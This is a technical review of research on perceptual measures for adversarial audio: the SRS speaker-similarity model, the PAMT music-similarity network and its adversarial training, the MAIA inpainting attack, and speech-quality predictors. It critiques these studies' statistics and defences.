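Duan and colleagues expected to need new ratings and a new model to apply their approach to speech. Five of the six researchers did this work in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, a 2023 preprint that Duan, Qu and colleagues presented at NDSS, a security conference, in 2024. They wanted to alter a recording of one person so that a speaker recogniser, a program that identifies people by their voices, would attribute it to someone else. To measure how the altered speech sounded to people, they ran a second listening study and fitted a new random forest to the ratings. They call its prediction the speech-regression score, or SRS.

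### The method moved to speech, but the music model did not

The researchers reused their 2022 procedure but not the 2022 forest. They list qDev among the measures they considered, note that they had trained it on music, and fit SRS instead. Their comparison of measures includes no result for qDev on speech.

The researchers could easily have obtained that figure by running the 2022 forest on the new speech clips and calculating the Spearman correlation between its predictions and the new ratings. The strength of the correlation would have helped show whether the forest had learned something general about hearing or mostly about music clips with added noise and notes.

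There are two reasons to expect a weak one. Some of the speech alterations, such as a voice shifted by two octaves, resemble nothing in the 60 music pairs. Speech also contains sounds like "s" and "f" that have no fundamental frequency, so the pitch estimates used in two of the four features mean little for those sounds. The speech study doesn't test this argument.

### The clips and the question

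The researchers took 30 recorded utterances, each 5 to 15 seconds long, from the dataset behind NISQA, a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings of speech quality. They used 90 altered clips, 30 of each kind:

| Kind of alteration | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Noise | Used speech with Gaussian noise at SNRs from 0 to 30 dB, from the NISQA dataset |
| Environmental sounds | Added natural sounds, machines, human sounds, animals or music, with six clips from each category |
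| Changed pitch or rhythm | Added a copy of the voice shifted up or down by 25 semitones, or played the speech at between half and twice its normal speed |

A shift of 25 semitones multiplies or divides every frequency by about 4.2. A man's voice at 120 Hz would move up to about 510 Hz or down to about 28 Hz. Because the researchers mixed the shifted copy with the original, listeners would have heard a strange second voice alongside the normal one.

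Thirty student volunteers who reported no hearing problems compared each altered clip with its original. They rated how similar the speakers sounded, from 1 (very different) to 7 (very similar).

This question differs from the one in the music study, where the ratings depended on how noticeable and how noisy a change was. If a dog barks behind a sentence, listeners will notice, but the speaker is obviously the same person, so a listener who follows the instructions should give the pair a 7. A slight change of pitch may be much harder to notice and still make the speaker sound like someone else.

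Speaker similarity is a sensible measure for this attack, which aims to make the program identify a different speaker while people still hear the original one. It doesn't measure whether people would notice that someone had altered the recording. The researchers don't always distinguish the two. Their introduction describes the same ratings as scores for speech quality, from worst to best, and the conference slides for *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* label the ends of the scale just "least similarity" and "most similarity". If the listeners saw the shorter wording, some may have judged the speaker and others the whole clip.

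The clips with environmental sounds got the best average ratings of the three groups. The wording could account for part of this, because a bark or a running brook doesn't change the voice. The researchers then built their attack from environmental sounds.

The new scale also runs in the opposite direction, since a high qDev is bad and a high SRS is good. This seems to have caused an error in the paper's formula for the attack, which adds a weighted SRS to a quantity that the program minimises. With a positive weight, that would reward clips for sounding less like the original speaker. Elsewhere the researchers use 8 − SRS, which increases as the speech gets worse, so the formula is probably a misprint.

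### How six measures compared

The researchers calculated how well SRS and five other measures agreed with the ratings. Besides NISQA, the two norms and SNR, they included the harmonics-to-noise ratio (HNR), which speech scientists use to measure hoarseness. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Measure | Noise | Environmental sounds | Changed pitch or rhythm | All 90 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
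| SRS | 0.7882 | 0.9566 | 0.9139 | 0.9187 |
| NISQA | 0.8409 | 0.7280 | 0.2978 | 0.1434 |
| HNR | 0.7303 | 0.5355 | 0.1173 | 0.0785 |
| SNR | 0.3956 | 0.4152 | 0.0397 | 0.1331 |
| L2 norm | −0.9349 | −0.2843 | −0.0985 | −0.3691 |
| L-infinity norm | −0.9229 | −0.4761 | −0.0097 | −0.4603 |

The norms should have negative correlations, because a larger perturbation ought to make the speech less similar. The relevant measure is each correlation's distance from zero.

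In the last column, SRS is far ahead of everything else. On noise alone it comes fourth, behind both norms and NISQA. The researchers mention that the L2 norm beat SRS on noise, but not that the other two did. With only 30 noisy clips, the gap between SRS and NISQA could easily be due to chance. The gap between SRS and the L2 norm is larger and less likely to be due to chance.

Pearson correlation gives a different order on noise, with SRS first at 0.94, NISQA at 0.93 and the L2 norm at −0.77. The L2 norm probably does worse because its relation to the ratings is curved. Suppose listeners rate the same sentence 1, 3, 5 and 7 when the noise is at 0, 10, 20 and 30 dB SNR. Each 10 dB step divides the norm by about 3.2, so the norms are in the proportions 1, 0.32, 0.10 and 0.03. The norms put the four clips in the correct order, but the Pearson correlation is only −0.91 because the points don't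 lie on a straight line.

The correlation of 0.40 for SNR on noise is odd. SNR compares the L2 norm of the speech with that of the perturbation, so SNR and the L2 norm can rank clips differently only if the speech varies in level or length. Length can't explain much, since tripling it changes the norm by only about 5 dB. For the L2 norm to reach −0.93 and SNR only 0.40, the volume of the recordings would have to vary widely, with a standard deviation of very roughly 9 dB or more. The researchers also report that ratings of the noisy speech rose steadily with SNR, which fits badly with such a weak correlation. Either the recordings did differ that much or there is a mistake somewhere, and until someone finds out which, the 0.40 is poor evidence against SNR.

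None of the ready-made measures works well for changed pitch or rhythm. For the norms and SNR, speeding up a sentence shows why. If a program subtracts the faster version from the original sample by sample, the two soon fall out of step, and the difference becomes about as large as that between two unrelated sentences. A change of 10% then gives almost the same norm as doubling the speed. (The paper doesn't explain how the researchers calculated norms for clips of different lengths.)

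NISQA's weakness there has at least two possible causes. The researchers suggest that its developers trained it on noise and environmental sounds, not on altered voices. Another possible cause is that NISQA predicts speech quality, whereas these listeners compared the speakers in two clips, and a clean recording can still sound like the wrong person. NISQA had an advantage on noise because the clips came from its own dataset, and it may have been trained on some of them.

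### How pooling hides a correlation

NISQA's correlation across all 90 clips is 0.14, which is lower than in any of the three groups. HNR's overall correlation is also lower than in any single group. This can happen when a measure ranks the clips within each group correctly but scores one group too high and another too low.

An invented example shows how. Six clips have a quality score from some program and an average rating of speaker similarity from listeners:

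| Invented clip | Quality score | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Loud traffic added | 2.0 | 5 |
| Moderate traffic added | 3.0 | 6 |
| Soft traffic added | 4.0 | 7 |
| Pitch changed a lot | 2.5 | 1 |
| Pitch changed moderately | 3.5 | 2 |
| Pitch changed slightly | 4.5 | 3 |

The score ranks the traffic clips in the same order as the listeners do, and the pitch clips too, so the Spearman correlation within each group is 1. Across all six clips, it is only 0.20. The program scores the pitch clips slightly higher because they are clean, but the listeners rate every pitch clip below every traffic clip because the voice has changed.

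So NISQA's 0.84 and 0.14 can both be correct, and which one matters depends on the alterations being compared. Someone who only adds noise needs to compare noisy clips with one another, and on these figures the L2 norm or NISQA would do that at least as well as SRS, without new ratings. An attack that can choose between a hiss, a bark and a shifted voice has to compare different kinds of alteration, so the pooled correlation is the relevant one.

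SRS had an advantage in that comparison because the researchers fitted it to ratings of all three kinds of alteration, so the forest could learn how each kind compares with the others. A large pitch deviation, for example, may be enough for the forest to identify a clip as an altered voice. It has no such information about a fourth kind of alteration, such as an echo or a bad phone line, and might be as far off on those clips as NISQA was on altered voices.

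The separate columns also give more reason to suspect that pooling hurt the older measures in the music study. In the speech study, the L2 norm's correlation is −0.93 on noise alone and −0.37 on everything together, so in the music study its correlation on noisy songs alone may have been much stronger than the pooled 0.39.

Other research supports the norms' poor reputation. According to SoS-VO's news summary *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning*, researchers at the University of the Basque Country found that the distortion metrics used to assess audio perturbations do not reliably measure human perception. The noise column suggests a narrower conclusion, that norms can be reliable for one kind of sound and nearly useless for a mixture.

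### Which norm is better, and how the answer travelled

The two listening studies disagree about which norm follows the ratings more closely. Ignoring the signs, which depend on the direction of the scale, the Spearman correlations are:

| Clips | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|
| Music, all 60 pairs | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Speech, all 90 clips | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Speech, noise only | 0.93 | 0.92 |
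| Speech, environmental sounds only | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Speech, changed pitch or rhythm only | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The L2 norm did better for music, but the L-infinity norm did better overall for speech. With 90 clips, a difference between 0.37 and 0.46 could easily be chance, so the speech study doesn't establish that the L-infinity norm is better, but it also doesn't support the idea that the L2 norm is better in general. The two norms are practically equal on noise. Most of the L-infinity norm's lead comes from the environmental sounds, perhaps because a bark or a slammed door has a high peak but little total energy, though the researchers don't test this.

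Later work has cited the music result as if it applied to speech. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *E2E-VGuard*, describe a tool that adds perturbations to recordings of a person's voice to stop others from cloning it. They limit how audible the perturbation is with a masking penalty like Qin and colleagues', then add a penalty on the L2 norm because "Duan et al." found that it correlates best with human perception among the Lp norms. They are citing the 2022 music study, not the speech study by the same first author.

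The citation also overstates the finding. Duan and colleagues compared only two norms, and they presented the better norm's 0.39 as evidence that norms are not well related to perception. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper as a reason to include an L2 norm, although Duan and colleagues argued for replacing it.

The choice of the L2 norm may still be harmless. The perturbations in *E2E-VGuard* come from following a gradient, which usually produces noise-like sounds, and the L2 norm did very well on noisy speech. The speech study's noise results, though not its overall figures, would therefore have been a better source for Zhang and colleagues to cite. The speech study itself used the L-infinity norm for its noise-based attack, citing that norm's good performance in the comparison, although the L2 norm did slightly better on noise.

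Zhang and colleagues removed the L2 penalty and the masking penalty together, so their experiments don't show whether the L2 penalty helped listeners. SNR fell from 18.5 to 12.9 dB, and the score from PESQ, an algorithm that predicts ratings of speech quality, fell from 1.95 to 1.54. The loss of either penalty could have lowered the PESQ score, and SNR should fall without a penalty on the L2 norm regardless of what people hear.

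Researchers still commonly infer what people hear from a computed score. *An Effective Energy Mask-based Adversarial Evasion Attacks against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition* (2026), for example, takes a small drop in PESQ as a sign that listeners would notice little distortion.

### Whether SRS was tested on its own training clips

The correlations for SRS are hard to interpret because the researchers don't say which clips they used to train the forest. They write that they trained it on "our speech samples", then report its correlation with the ratings from the same listening study. They mention no separate test clips and no cross-validation, and unlike the 2022 paper, this one gives no mean squared error for the model. They seem to have used all 90 clips for both training and testing.

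If so, the overall correlation of 0.92 is weak evidence, for the same reason as the music model's 0.96.

The situation may be better than that, because the Spearman correlation for SRS on noise is only 0.79, which is low for a forest that has memorised its clips. The researchers may have limited the size of the trees or held back some clips without saying so. Or many noisy clips may have had nearly the same rating, in which case small errors would scramble their order without much effect on the Pearson correlation of 0.94.

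Cross-validation would have resolved this. Because the 90 clips seem to come from the same 30 utterances, it would be best to hold out all the altered clips of an utterance together. Otherwise the forest could be tested on an utterance that was also in its training data with a different sound added. The researchers could also have trained SRS on two of the three groups and tested it on the third to see how well it works on new kinds of alteration.

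### Ratings from 45 new listeners

At the end of the project, the researchers recruited 45 more students, aged 18 to 35, who knew nothing about the earlier study, and asked them to rate finished clips on the same scale. Some clips came from the researchers' own attack, and others from two rival attacks, Smack and QFA2SR. Smack changes the rhythm and intonation of the speech.

The paper prints four average ratings that can be set beside the average SRS for the same attack. "Same gender" means that the person speaking and the person the program was meant to hear were both men or both women:

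| Attack | SRS | New listeners | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own, same gender | 4.77 | 5.39 | 0.62 |
| Smack, same gender | 4.51 | 4.61 | 0.10 |
| QFA2SR, same gender | 2.75 | 3.62 | 0.87 |
| The researchers' own, different gender | 4.45 | 4.80 | 0.35 |

SRS ranked the three attacks in the same order as the listeners did, but its scores were always too low, by up to 0.87 points on a scale that spans six points. A rule such as "accept anything above 5" would therefore reject clips that listeners had found good enough.

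This is the best evidence that SRS works on speech it wasn't fitted to. The researchers' own attack used pitch-shifted environmental sounds, which the original 90 clips didn't include, and the predictions were still within about 0.6 points. SRS was too low for the attack's clips, which is also reassuring. The attack chose its sounds partly by their SRS, so if it had been exploiting mistakes in the model, SRS should have been too high.

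But three attacks are very few for judging a ranking, and averages can agree even when predictions for individual clips are badly wrong. The researchers report neither a correlation nor an MSE for the individual clips, though the music study reported MSEs for its new listeners. The two columns may also cover different recordings. The SRS averages seem to include only clips that fooled a voice assistant, because the paper leaves SRS blank where an attack never succeeded. If so, Smack's 4.51 comes from just eight clips, and the researchers don't say whether the listeners heard those eight or others.

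The paper's introduction claims that the attack's "human perception score" was 10.7% better than Smack's and 44.9% better than QFA2SR's. Both figures can be reproduced from the average SRS, so they are probably the model's predictions rather than ratings by people. The 44.9% seems to come from dividing the difference by the attack's own score. Dividing by QFA2SR's score, just as the 10.7% was calculated by dividing by Smack's, would give about 81%.

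The listeners' average of 5.39 means that the altered recordings still sounded a good deal like the original speaker, but the alterations may still have been easy to hear. The researchers tried sounds including hail, alarms and a running brook, and they report no test in which people heard a clip alone and said whether anything seemed wrong with it.

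## A larger music listening study and a model trained for defence

The regression models for music and speech came from small listening studies of 60 and 90 altered clips. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) collected listeners' judgments of 18,000 altered clips. They used these judgments to test existing similarity measures and their own neural network, the Perceptually-Aligned MERT Transformer (PAMT). They wanted a measure that could help train music software to withstand alterations that listeners barely notice.

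### The clips and the listeners

The researchers took 1,000 tracks from three public music collections, cut them into 10-second clips, and altered the clips in six ways:

| Alteration | Range of strengths |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | L2 norm limited to between 1% and 100% of the music's average level |
| Uniform noise | Largest sample limited to between 0.1% and 1% of the music's largest sample |
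| Noise in one Bark band | 10% to 50% of the music's energy in that band |
| Pitch shift | Up to five semitones up or down |
| Speed change | 80% to 120% of the original speed |
| Dynamic range compression | Threshold of −30 to −10 dB, ratio of 2:1 to 8:1 |

Dynamic range compression turns down everything louder than a threshold. At a ratio of 8:1, a passage 16 dB above the threshold ends up 2 dB above it.

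Liu and colleagues say the six alterations simulate common adversarial attacks, but they didn't design any of them to fool a detector. The noise is random, and the other changes are ordinary edits. A perturbation optimised against a detector could sound quite different from random noise of the same strength.

Six versions of 3,000 originals make 18,000 pairs. The paper mentions 3,000 "reference tracks" in one place but 1,000 in another. The figures would agree if the researchers took three clips from each of 1,000 tracks. The paper doesn't say how they divided the data, so in that case clips from one track could have ended up in both the training and test sets, which would make the test somewhat easier.

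The 200 volunteers, 50 of whom had a background in music, listened on their own headphones. In one task, they rated how similar an altered clip was to its original, from 1 (identical) to 5 (dissimilar), and at least five people rated each pair. In the other, a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), they chose which of two altered versions sounded closer to the original. The six versions of each original make 15 pairings, and the task had 45,000 trials in total.

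If the volunteers shared the work equally, each gave 450 ratings and 225 choices. Playing every clip once would take more than four hours, and the paper mentions no attention checks. However, the questions are better worded than those in the 2022 music study, because they are about similarity and don't mention noise.

### What the forced choices measure

Each altered clip's 2AFC score is the number of times listeners chose it, from 0 to 5. Liu and colleagues consider these scores more robust than the ratings. But a score only ranks a clip against the other five versions of the same original. If all six versions of a piano piece are nearly perfect and all six versions of a rock song are badly damaged, the best rock clip can still score 5 and the worst piano clip 0.

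This limits how well any measure can do if the researchers pooled clips from different songs, which the paper doesn't make clear. Suppose there are $n$ versions of each song, all drawn independently from the same range of perceived deviations, and listeners never make a mistake. Even a perfect measure of perceived deviation would then have a correlation with the scores of only

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n+1}} = \sqrt{\frac{5}{7}} \approx 0.85$$

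The limit would be higher if some kinds of alteration nearly always sound worse than others. Listeners' mistakes would lower it. The scores probably contain many mistakes, because 45,000 trials allow only one answer for each pairing.

Judging by the numbers, each original had one version of each kind, so listeners never compared soft noise with loud noise on the same clip. A rule that always put the six kinds in the same order, for example with uniform noise closest to the original and pitch shifts furthest away, might score well without analysing the audio. Liu and colleagues don't report average scores for each kind, which would show how well such a rule works.

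### How existing measures did

These are the results on the test clips, compared with the 2AFC scores:

| Measure | Spearman correlation | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| NOMAD (speech) | 0.21 | 53.1% |
| CDPAM (speech) | 0.22 | 53.5% |
| SNR | 0.261 | 56.1% |
| SESQA (speech) | 0.27 | 55.2% |
| PEMO-Q (model of hearing) | 0.307 | 58.1% |
| Log-spectral distance | 0.315 | 57.0% |
| Fréchet audio distance, VGGish | 0.33 | 57.9% |
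| Fréchet audio distance, best PANNs version | 0.38 | 60.3% |
| Fréchet audio distance, MERT | 0.44 | 63.1% |
| MERT with a simple added network | 0.55 | 68.5% |
| PAMT | 0.65 | 81.2% |

The Fréchet audio distance uses a neural network to turn short stretches of sound into lists of numbers called embeddings, then compares the average and spread of the embeddings from two recordings. The results depend on the network and were best with MERT, which other researchers had trained on music. Three of the weaker measures were developed for speech, including CDPAM, which Kitłowski and colleagues used to assess altered songs.

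Correlations with the five-point ratings were even lower, from 0.18 for SNR to 0.35 for the Fréchet distance with MERT. The paper does not report this correlation for PAMT.

The F1 score combines two error rates for a yes-or-no decision, in this case whether an alteration is noticeable. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided which clips were noticeable, and 2AFC scores give only an order, so they can't determine this on their own. If half the clips counted as noticeable, a program that called every clip noticeable would get an F1 score of 66.7%, higher than any of the ready-made measures but clearly below PAMT's 81.2%.

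### How PAMT compares two clips

PAMT starts with MERT, which turns a clip into a sequence of embeddings of 768 numbers each. The researchers left MERT's weights unchanged and trained only the parts they added. The main addition is a small four-layer transformer, a network that can use information from the whole sequence when it processes any one moment. It reduces each embedding to 128 numbers.

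During training, a program alters each clip and records what it did, such as "pitch shift, three semitones". A second small network turns this description into a list of 64 numbers, $c$, which then adjusts every layer of the transformer:

$$\text{FiLM}(h, c) = \gamma(c) \odot h + \beta(c)$$

Here $h$ is the output of part of the layer, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists element by element. The scale $\gamma(c)$ and shift $\beta(c)$ depend on the alteration. For instance, if one element of $h$ mostly reflects the music's key, the network can learn to multiply it by nearly zero when the clip is pitch-shifted.

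Finally, PAMT averages the embeddings over time to get one list of 128 numbers, $\bar z$, for each clip. The distance between a clip $A$ and its altered version $A'$ is

$$d_{\text{PAMT}}(A', A) = \|\bar z(A') - \bar z(A)\|_2$$

Every step is smooth enough to have a gradient, so an optimiser can work with this distance directly, as it can't with qDev.

### A loss without ratings

Duan and colleagues fitted qDev to listeners' ratings. Liu and colleagues instead trained PAMT with a contrastive loss, which doesn't contain any ratings:

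$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(z,\,z')/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(z,\,z')/\tau} + \sum_k e^{\text{sim}(z,\,z_k)/\tau}}\right]$$

Here, $z$ is the original, $z'$ is its altered version, and the $z_k$ are other clips in the same training batch of 32. The similarity $\text{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two averaged embeddings, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction. The temperature $\tau$, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss.

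Suppose there are only two other clips, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to the original. If the altered version has a similarity of 0.9, the fraction is 0.94 and the loss is 0.07. If it has a similarity of 0.7, the fraction drops to 0.67 and the loss rises to 0.41. Training therefore makes altered clips more similar to their originals and different clips less similar to each other.

The loss pulls badly damaged clips towards their originals in the same way as nearly perfect ones. If training succeeded completely, every altered version would have the same embedding as its original, and PAMT could no longer rank them. Its ranking must come from the distances left after training, which remain because some alterations are harder to cancel than others. The harder ones may well be those that people find most obvious, but the loss does not require this.

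Ratings do affect PAMT in another way, because the researchers stopped training when the Spearman correlation with listeners' judgments on a validation set stopped improving. They describe only a split into 80% training and 20% test data, so the validation set may have been the test set. If it was, the 0.65 is too high, though probably only slightly, since the test set has about 3,600 clips and there were at most 100 rounds of training to choose from.

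The pitch shifts show the conflict between cancelling alterations and measuring them. The paper describes the training alterations as imperceptible, but a shift of five semitones turns a C into an F. The researchers drew the shifts evenly from the whole range, so about 80% of them were larger than a semitone, and many listeners would immediately notice a change of that size after hearing the original. A measure of how different two clips sound should take account of key, even though ignoring it helps to recognise cover versions, which bands often play in a different key.

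### When nobody knows the alteration

PAMT's transformer needs a description of the alteration, which researchers have when they made the altered clip themselves. Someone defending a music service receives only the finished file. The paper doesn't say what PAMT uses as a description in that case, or what it used in the test that gave 0.65.

If the researchers gave PAMT the true description, the test was easier than real use, because PAMT would have received the kind and strength of each alteration, and the kind alone may predict many of the listeners' choices. If they gave it a neutral description, such as a list of zeros, the 0.65 would be a fairer guide to real use, but they don't mention training the network with one. They could also have estimated the description from the audio. That could work for a pitch shift, but an optimised perturbation or an added clarinet matches none of the six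 kinds.

The simpler network in the comparison, which reached 0.55, used the same frozen MERT and altered clips but no description, so it gives a rough idea of what PAMT might achieve without one. The gap of 0.10 can't be credited to the description alone, because the simpler network also lacked the transformer. Training PAMT's transformer without the description would have separated the effect of the description from that of the transformer.

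### Comparing 0.65 with qDev's 0.96

PAMT's correlation of 0.65 looks much worse than the 0.96 that Duan and colleagues reported for qDev, but the two figures come from very different tests:

| | qDev | PAMT |
|---|---|---|
| Altered clips | 60 pairs, with added noise or notes | About 3,600 test pairs, six kinds of alteration |
| Listeners' task | Rate how noticeable and noisy the change is | Choose the closer of two versions |
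| Answers behind each clip's score | 35 ratings, averaged | 5 choices |
| Fitted to listeners' ratings | Yes | No, except in deciding when to stop |
| Tested on clips held back from training | Probably not | Yes, according to the paper |

Nearly all these differences favour qDev, and the highest figure PAMT could reach may be well below 1, so the figures don't show which model is better.

SNR is the only measure used in both studies, with correlations of 0.01 in 2022 and 0.26 in 2025. The 2022 figure is based on only 60 pairs, so the two results may be consistent.

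Liu and colleagues cite the 2022 paper but leave qDev out of their comparison. They object that dynamic time warping, the method qDev uses to line up two clips, can't be used with gradients. This is a reason not to train a network with qDev, but they could still have calculated it for finished clips. They could also have fitted a new forest to the four features using their own ratings. The speed changes would have been an interesting test because time warping can cancel a steady change of tempo, so qDev might underestimate how different a clip sounds at 80% speed.

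### Defences against added instruments

In 2022, Duan and colleagues discussed several defences against their own attack but didn't test them. One was to compress or otherwise simplify uploads before checking them, which can remove faint perturbations. They expected this to fail because the added instruments create strong harmonics that survive compression. They also noted that YouTube doesn't reduce the quality of music in this way, though a detector could process a private copy and leave the published video unchanged.

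*Dompteur* (2021) describes a more thorough version of this defence for speech recognition. It removes sounds that a hearing model predicts to be inaudible, and trains the recogniser on the filtered speech. Attackers who knew about the defence could still fool the recogniser at some settings, but listeners could easily tell the altered recordings from normal ones. At a strict setting, the attack never succeeded. This is a good defence against perturbations hidden by masking, but it wouldn't remove a clarinet that people can hear and accept as part of the song.

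Duan and colleagues' second suggestion was to add pitch and rhythm to the fingerprint, since their attack leaves both almost unchanged. But estimating pitch takes much more computation than finding spectrogram peaks, and a melody-based fingerprint might confuse a recording with a cover version that someone else owns. Another approach is to train the fingerprint on altered clips, as Singh and colleagues did. Their fingerprints worked better when built on MERT or a similar music network than on networks trained from scratch or on other sounds. However, training on common edits doesn't protect a detector against the worst case that an attacker can find.

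Adversarial training aims to do that. During training, an attack program looks for the perturbation that does the most harm within a limit, and the detector learns to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the detector's weights, and $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the detector's answer is wrong. The usual limit is on the perturbation's Lp norm, and an added instrument can far exceed it, so the detector never trains on anything similar. A limit high enough to allow the instrument would also allow static at the same level, which could drown out the song. Duan and colleagues suggested limiting qDev instead, but the attack program needs a gradient and qDev doesn't have one, so they proposed looking for a smooth approximation. They also considered certified defences, which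 calculate an upper bound on the harm any allowed perturbation can do, but these have the same problem.

### The same idea for images

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, had already tried adversarial training with a learned measure of perception on images, and suggested extending it to audio. They limited how much an attack could change an image using LPIPS, which measures the distance between the activity that two images produce inside a neural network. When they asked people online whether pairs of images were the same or different, the average LPIPS distance for each attack correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the attack.

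They then tested image classifiers against five kinds of attack and counted an image as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all five. Accuracy was 32.5% after training with LPIPS, compared with 12.3% with the L2 norm and 0.5% with the L-infinity norm. The LPIPS classifier had not trained on any of the five attacks. An attack that used LPIPS as its own limit reduced its accuracy to 2.4%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% after ordinary training.

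### Training with PAMT

Liu and colleagues used the same kind of training with PAMT's distance as the limit:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d_{\text{PAMT}}(A', A) \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(\bar z(A')),\, y\big)\Big]$$

They tested it on recognising cover songs and on classifying music by genre. The cover-song score is mean average precision, which is 1 when the program ranks every other version of a song ahead of all unrelated ones. The genre score is the share of correct answers. "Under attack" means the worst result over a set of attacks:

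| Training | Cover songs, unaltered | Cover songs, under attack | Genre, unaltered | Genre, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.845 | 0.021 | 0.828 | 0.035 |
| Lp norm | 0.820 | 0.315 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| MERT with a simple network | 0.831 | 0.415 | 0.812 | 0.402 |
| PAMT | 0.835 | 0.535 | 0.818 | 0.465 |

PAMT did best under attack on both tasks and lost only about 0.01 on unaltered music. The 9.15% average improvement reported in the abstract matches the average gain in points over the simple MERT network (0.120 and 0.063 on the two tasks). The average gain over norm-based training is 17.75 points. Much of that came from using MERT, since the simple MERT network was already well ahead of norm-based training.

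The formula suggests a weakness. The classifier $f_\theta$ receives only the 128 numbers in $\bar z(A')$, and the limit applies to those same numbers. Whatever the attack program does to the audio, it can't do more harm than moving the numbers freely within the limit:

$$\max_{d_{\text{PAMT}}(A', A) \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(\bar z(A')), y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|u - \bar z(A)\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(u), y\big)$$

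The right-hand side is ordinary training with an L2 norm, applied to PAMT's embedding instead of the recording. It keeps the classifier's output stable when the embedding changes slightly. This helps against any alteration that PAMT places close to the original, but an attacker could look for an inaudible perturbation that moves the embedding a long way. That perturbation would fall outside the limit, so the training wouldn't cover it.

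Such perturbations are common for learned measures of image similarity. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* shows that imperceptible distortions made every metric it studied reverse its ranking of which image was closer to a reference. For audio, Kazempourradi and colleagues' successful attack on CLAP shows that faint perturbations can move a neural embedding. Liu and colleagues do not report attacking PAMT's distance itself.

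The paper also doesn't specify which attacks its final test used, how strong they were, or whether they could follow the gradient through PAMT. Without that information, 0.535 and 0.465 can't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows about it. The tests didn't include a copyright fingerprint or the 2022 instrument attack, so it's unknown whether PAMT would help a detector like YouTube's.

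### MAIA: regenerating parts of a song

In 2025, the same five researchers also published *MAIA*, a paper at the music-technology conference ISMIR. It describes an attack that alters music without using a model of listeners' ratings. The attack first finds the passages that most affect the target model's output. It uses gradients if it has access to the model's internals. Otherwise, it silences one short passage at a time and measures how much worse the output becomes per second of silence.

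A second neural network then regenerates those passages, a process called inpainting. Its developers trained it to fill gaps in recordings so that the result fits the surrounding music. The program adjusts the new passages to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{rec}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_{\text{att}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ measures how well the inpainting worked, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ is meant to push the target towards a wrong answer, and the two weights set the balance. (As printed, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ gets smaller as the target becomes more confident in the right answer, so its sign must be wrong.)

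Inpainting helps the new passages sound like music, but not necessarily like the original. A regenerated guitar phrase could be perfectly natural and still be obviously different to anyone who knows the song. To check this, the researchers asked 100 people to rate the altered music from 1 (highly noticeable) to 5 (no perceivable difference), the reverse of the direction in the PAMT study:

| Attack | Sees inside the target | Rating, cover songs | Rating, genre |
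|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA | Yes | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| C&W | Yes | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| PGD | Yes | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| MAIA | No | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| ZOO | No | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| NES | No | 2.8 | 2.5 |

The other four are general-purpose attacks that don't use inpainting. MAIA had the best ratings in each setting, but an average of 4.0 means listeners often noticed something, so the paper's phrase "largely imperceptible" is too strong. The paper doesn't say how many clips people rated or whether any were unaltered.

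The paper also used the Fréchet distance with MERT to judge the altered songs. On cover songs, this distance ranked the six attacks in the same order as the listeners did, except for one neighbouring pair that was reversed. The PAMT study found a correlation of just 0.44 for the same measure on individual clips. Averaging many clips removes much of the error, so a measure can be good enough to compare attacks even if it is unreliable for any one recording.

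MAIA's success rates are less clear. For attacks with access to the target, the results table gives 92.8% for cover songs and 93.5% for genre, but the text gives 93.5% and 94.5%. The *MAIA* project page gives 92.8%, so the table is probably right. A larger problem is that genre accuracy under this attack was still 46.6%. If the attack made the classifier wrong on 93.5% of the test clips, as the paper's definition of success implies, accuracy could not have been above 6.5%. Attacking only some of the clips wouldn't explain the gap, because the share of clips attacked would have to range from about 23% to 47% across the six attacks.

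The ratings are therefore more informative about MAIA than its success rates are. The paper ends by calling for defences that take perception into account, but the PAMT study doesn't list MAIA among the attacks it tested. None of the six alterations used to train PAMT resembles a regenerated passage.

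## Testing general speech-quality models on adversarial audio

Few researchers who alter audio fit their own model of listeners. Many use an existing neural network trained on people's judgments, such as NISQA or UTMOS. Developers built these networks to grade ordinary recordings and synthetic voices, not adversarial audio, so their scores may not match listeners' judgments of altered clips. The mismatch may grow when researchers optimise the clips to improve the score.

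### What the networks learn

NISQA and UTMOS are neural networks that predict a clip's mean opinion score (MOS), the average rating that listeners give its quality, usually from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Training adjusts each network's weights to bring its predictions close to listeners' ratings. This is regression, as with qDev, except that the networks learn their own features from the audio.

NISQA's developers collected their ratings online. Besides overall quality, NISQA predicts how noisy a clip is, how coloured its tone is, how broken up it is, and whether its loudness is right. *Attacking UTMOS* (Huang and Toda, 2026) reports that UTMOS was trained on synthetic speech from 187 text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems. UTMOS won a 2022 competition for speech-quality models, where its average score for each system had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with listeners' averages. Huang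 and Toda add that models of this type often do worse on sounds unlike their training data, including noisy speech and singing, which is a reason for caution about using them on songs.

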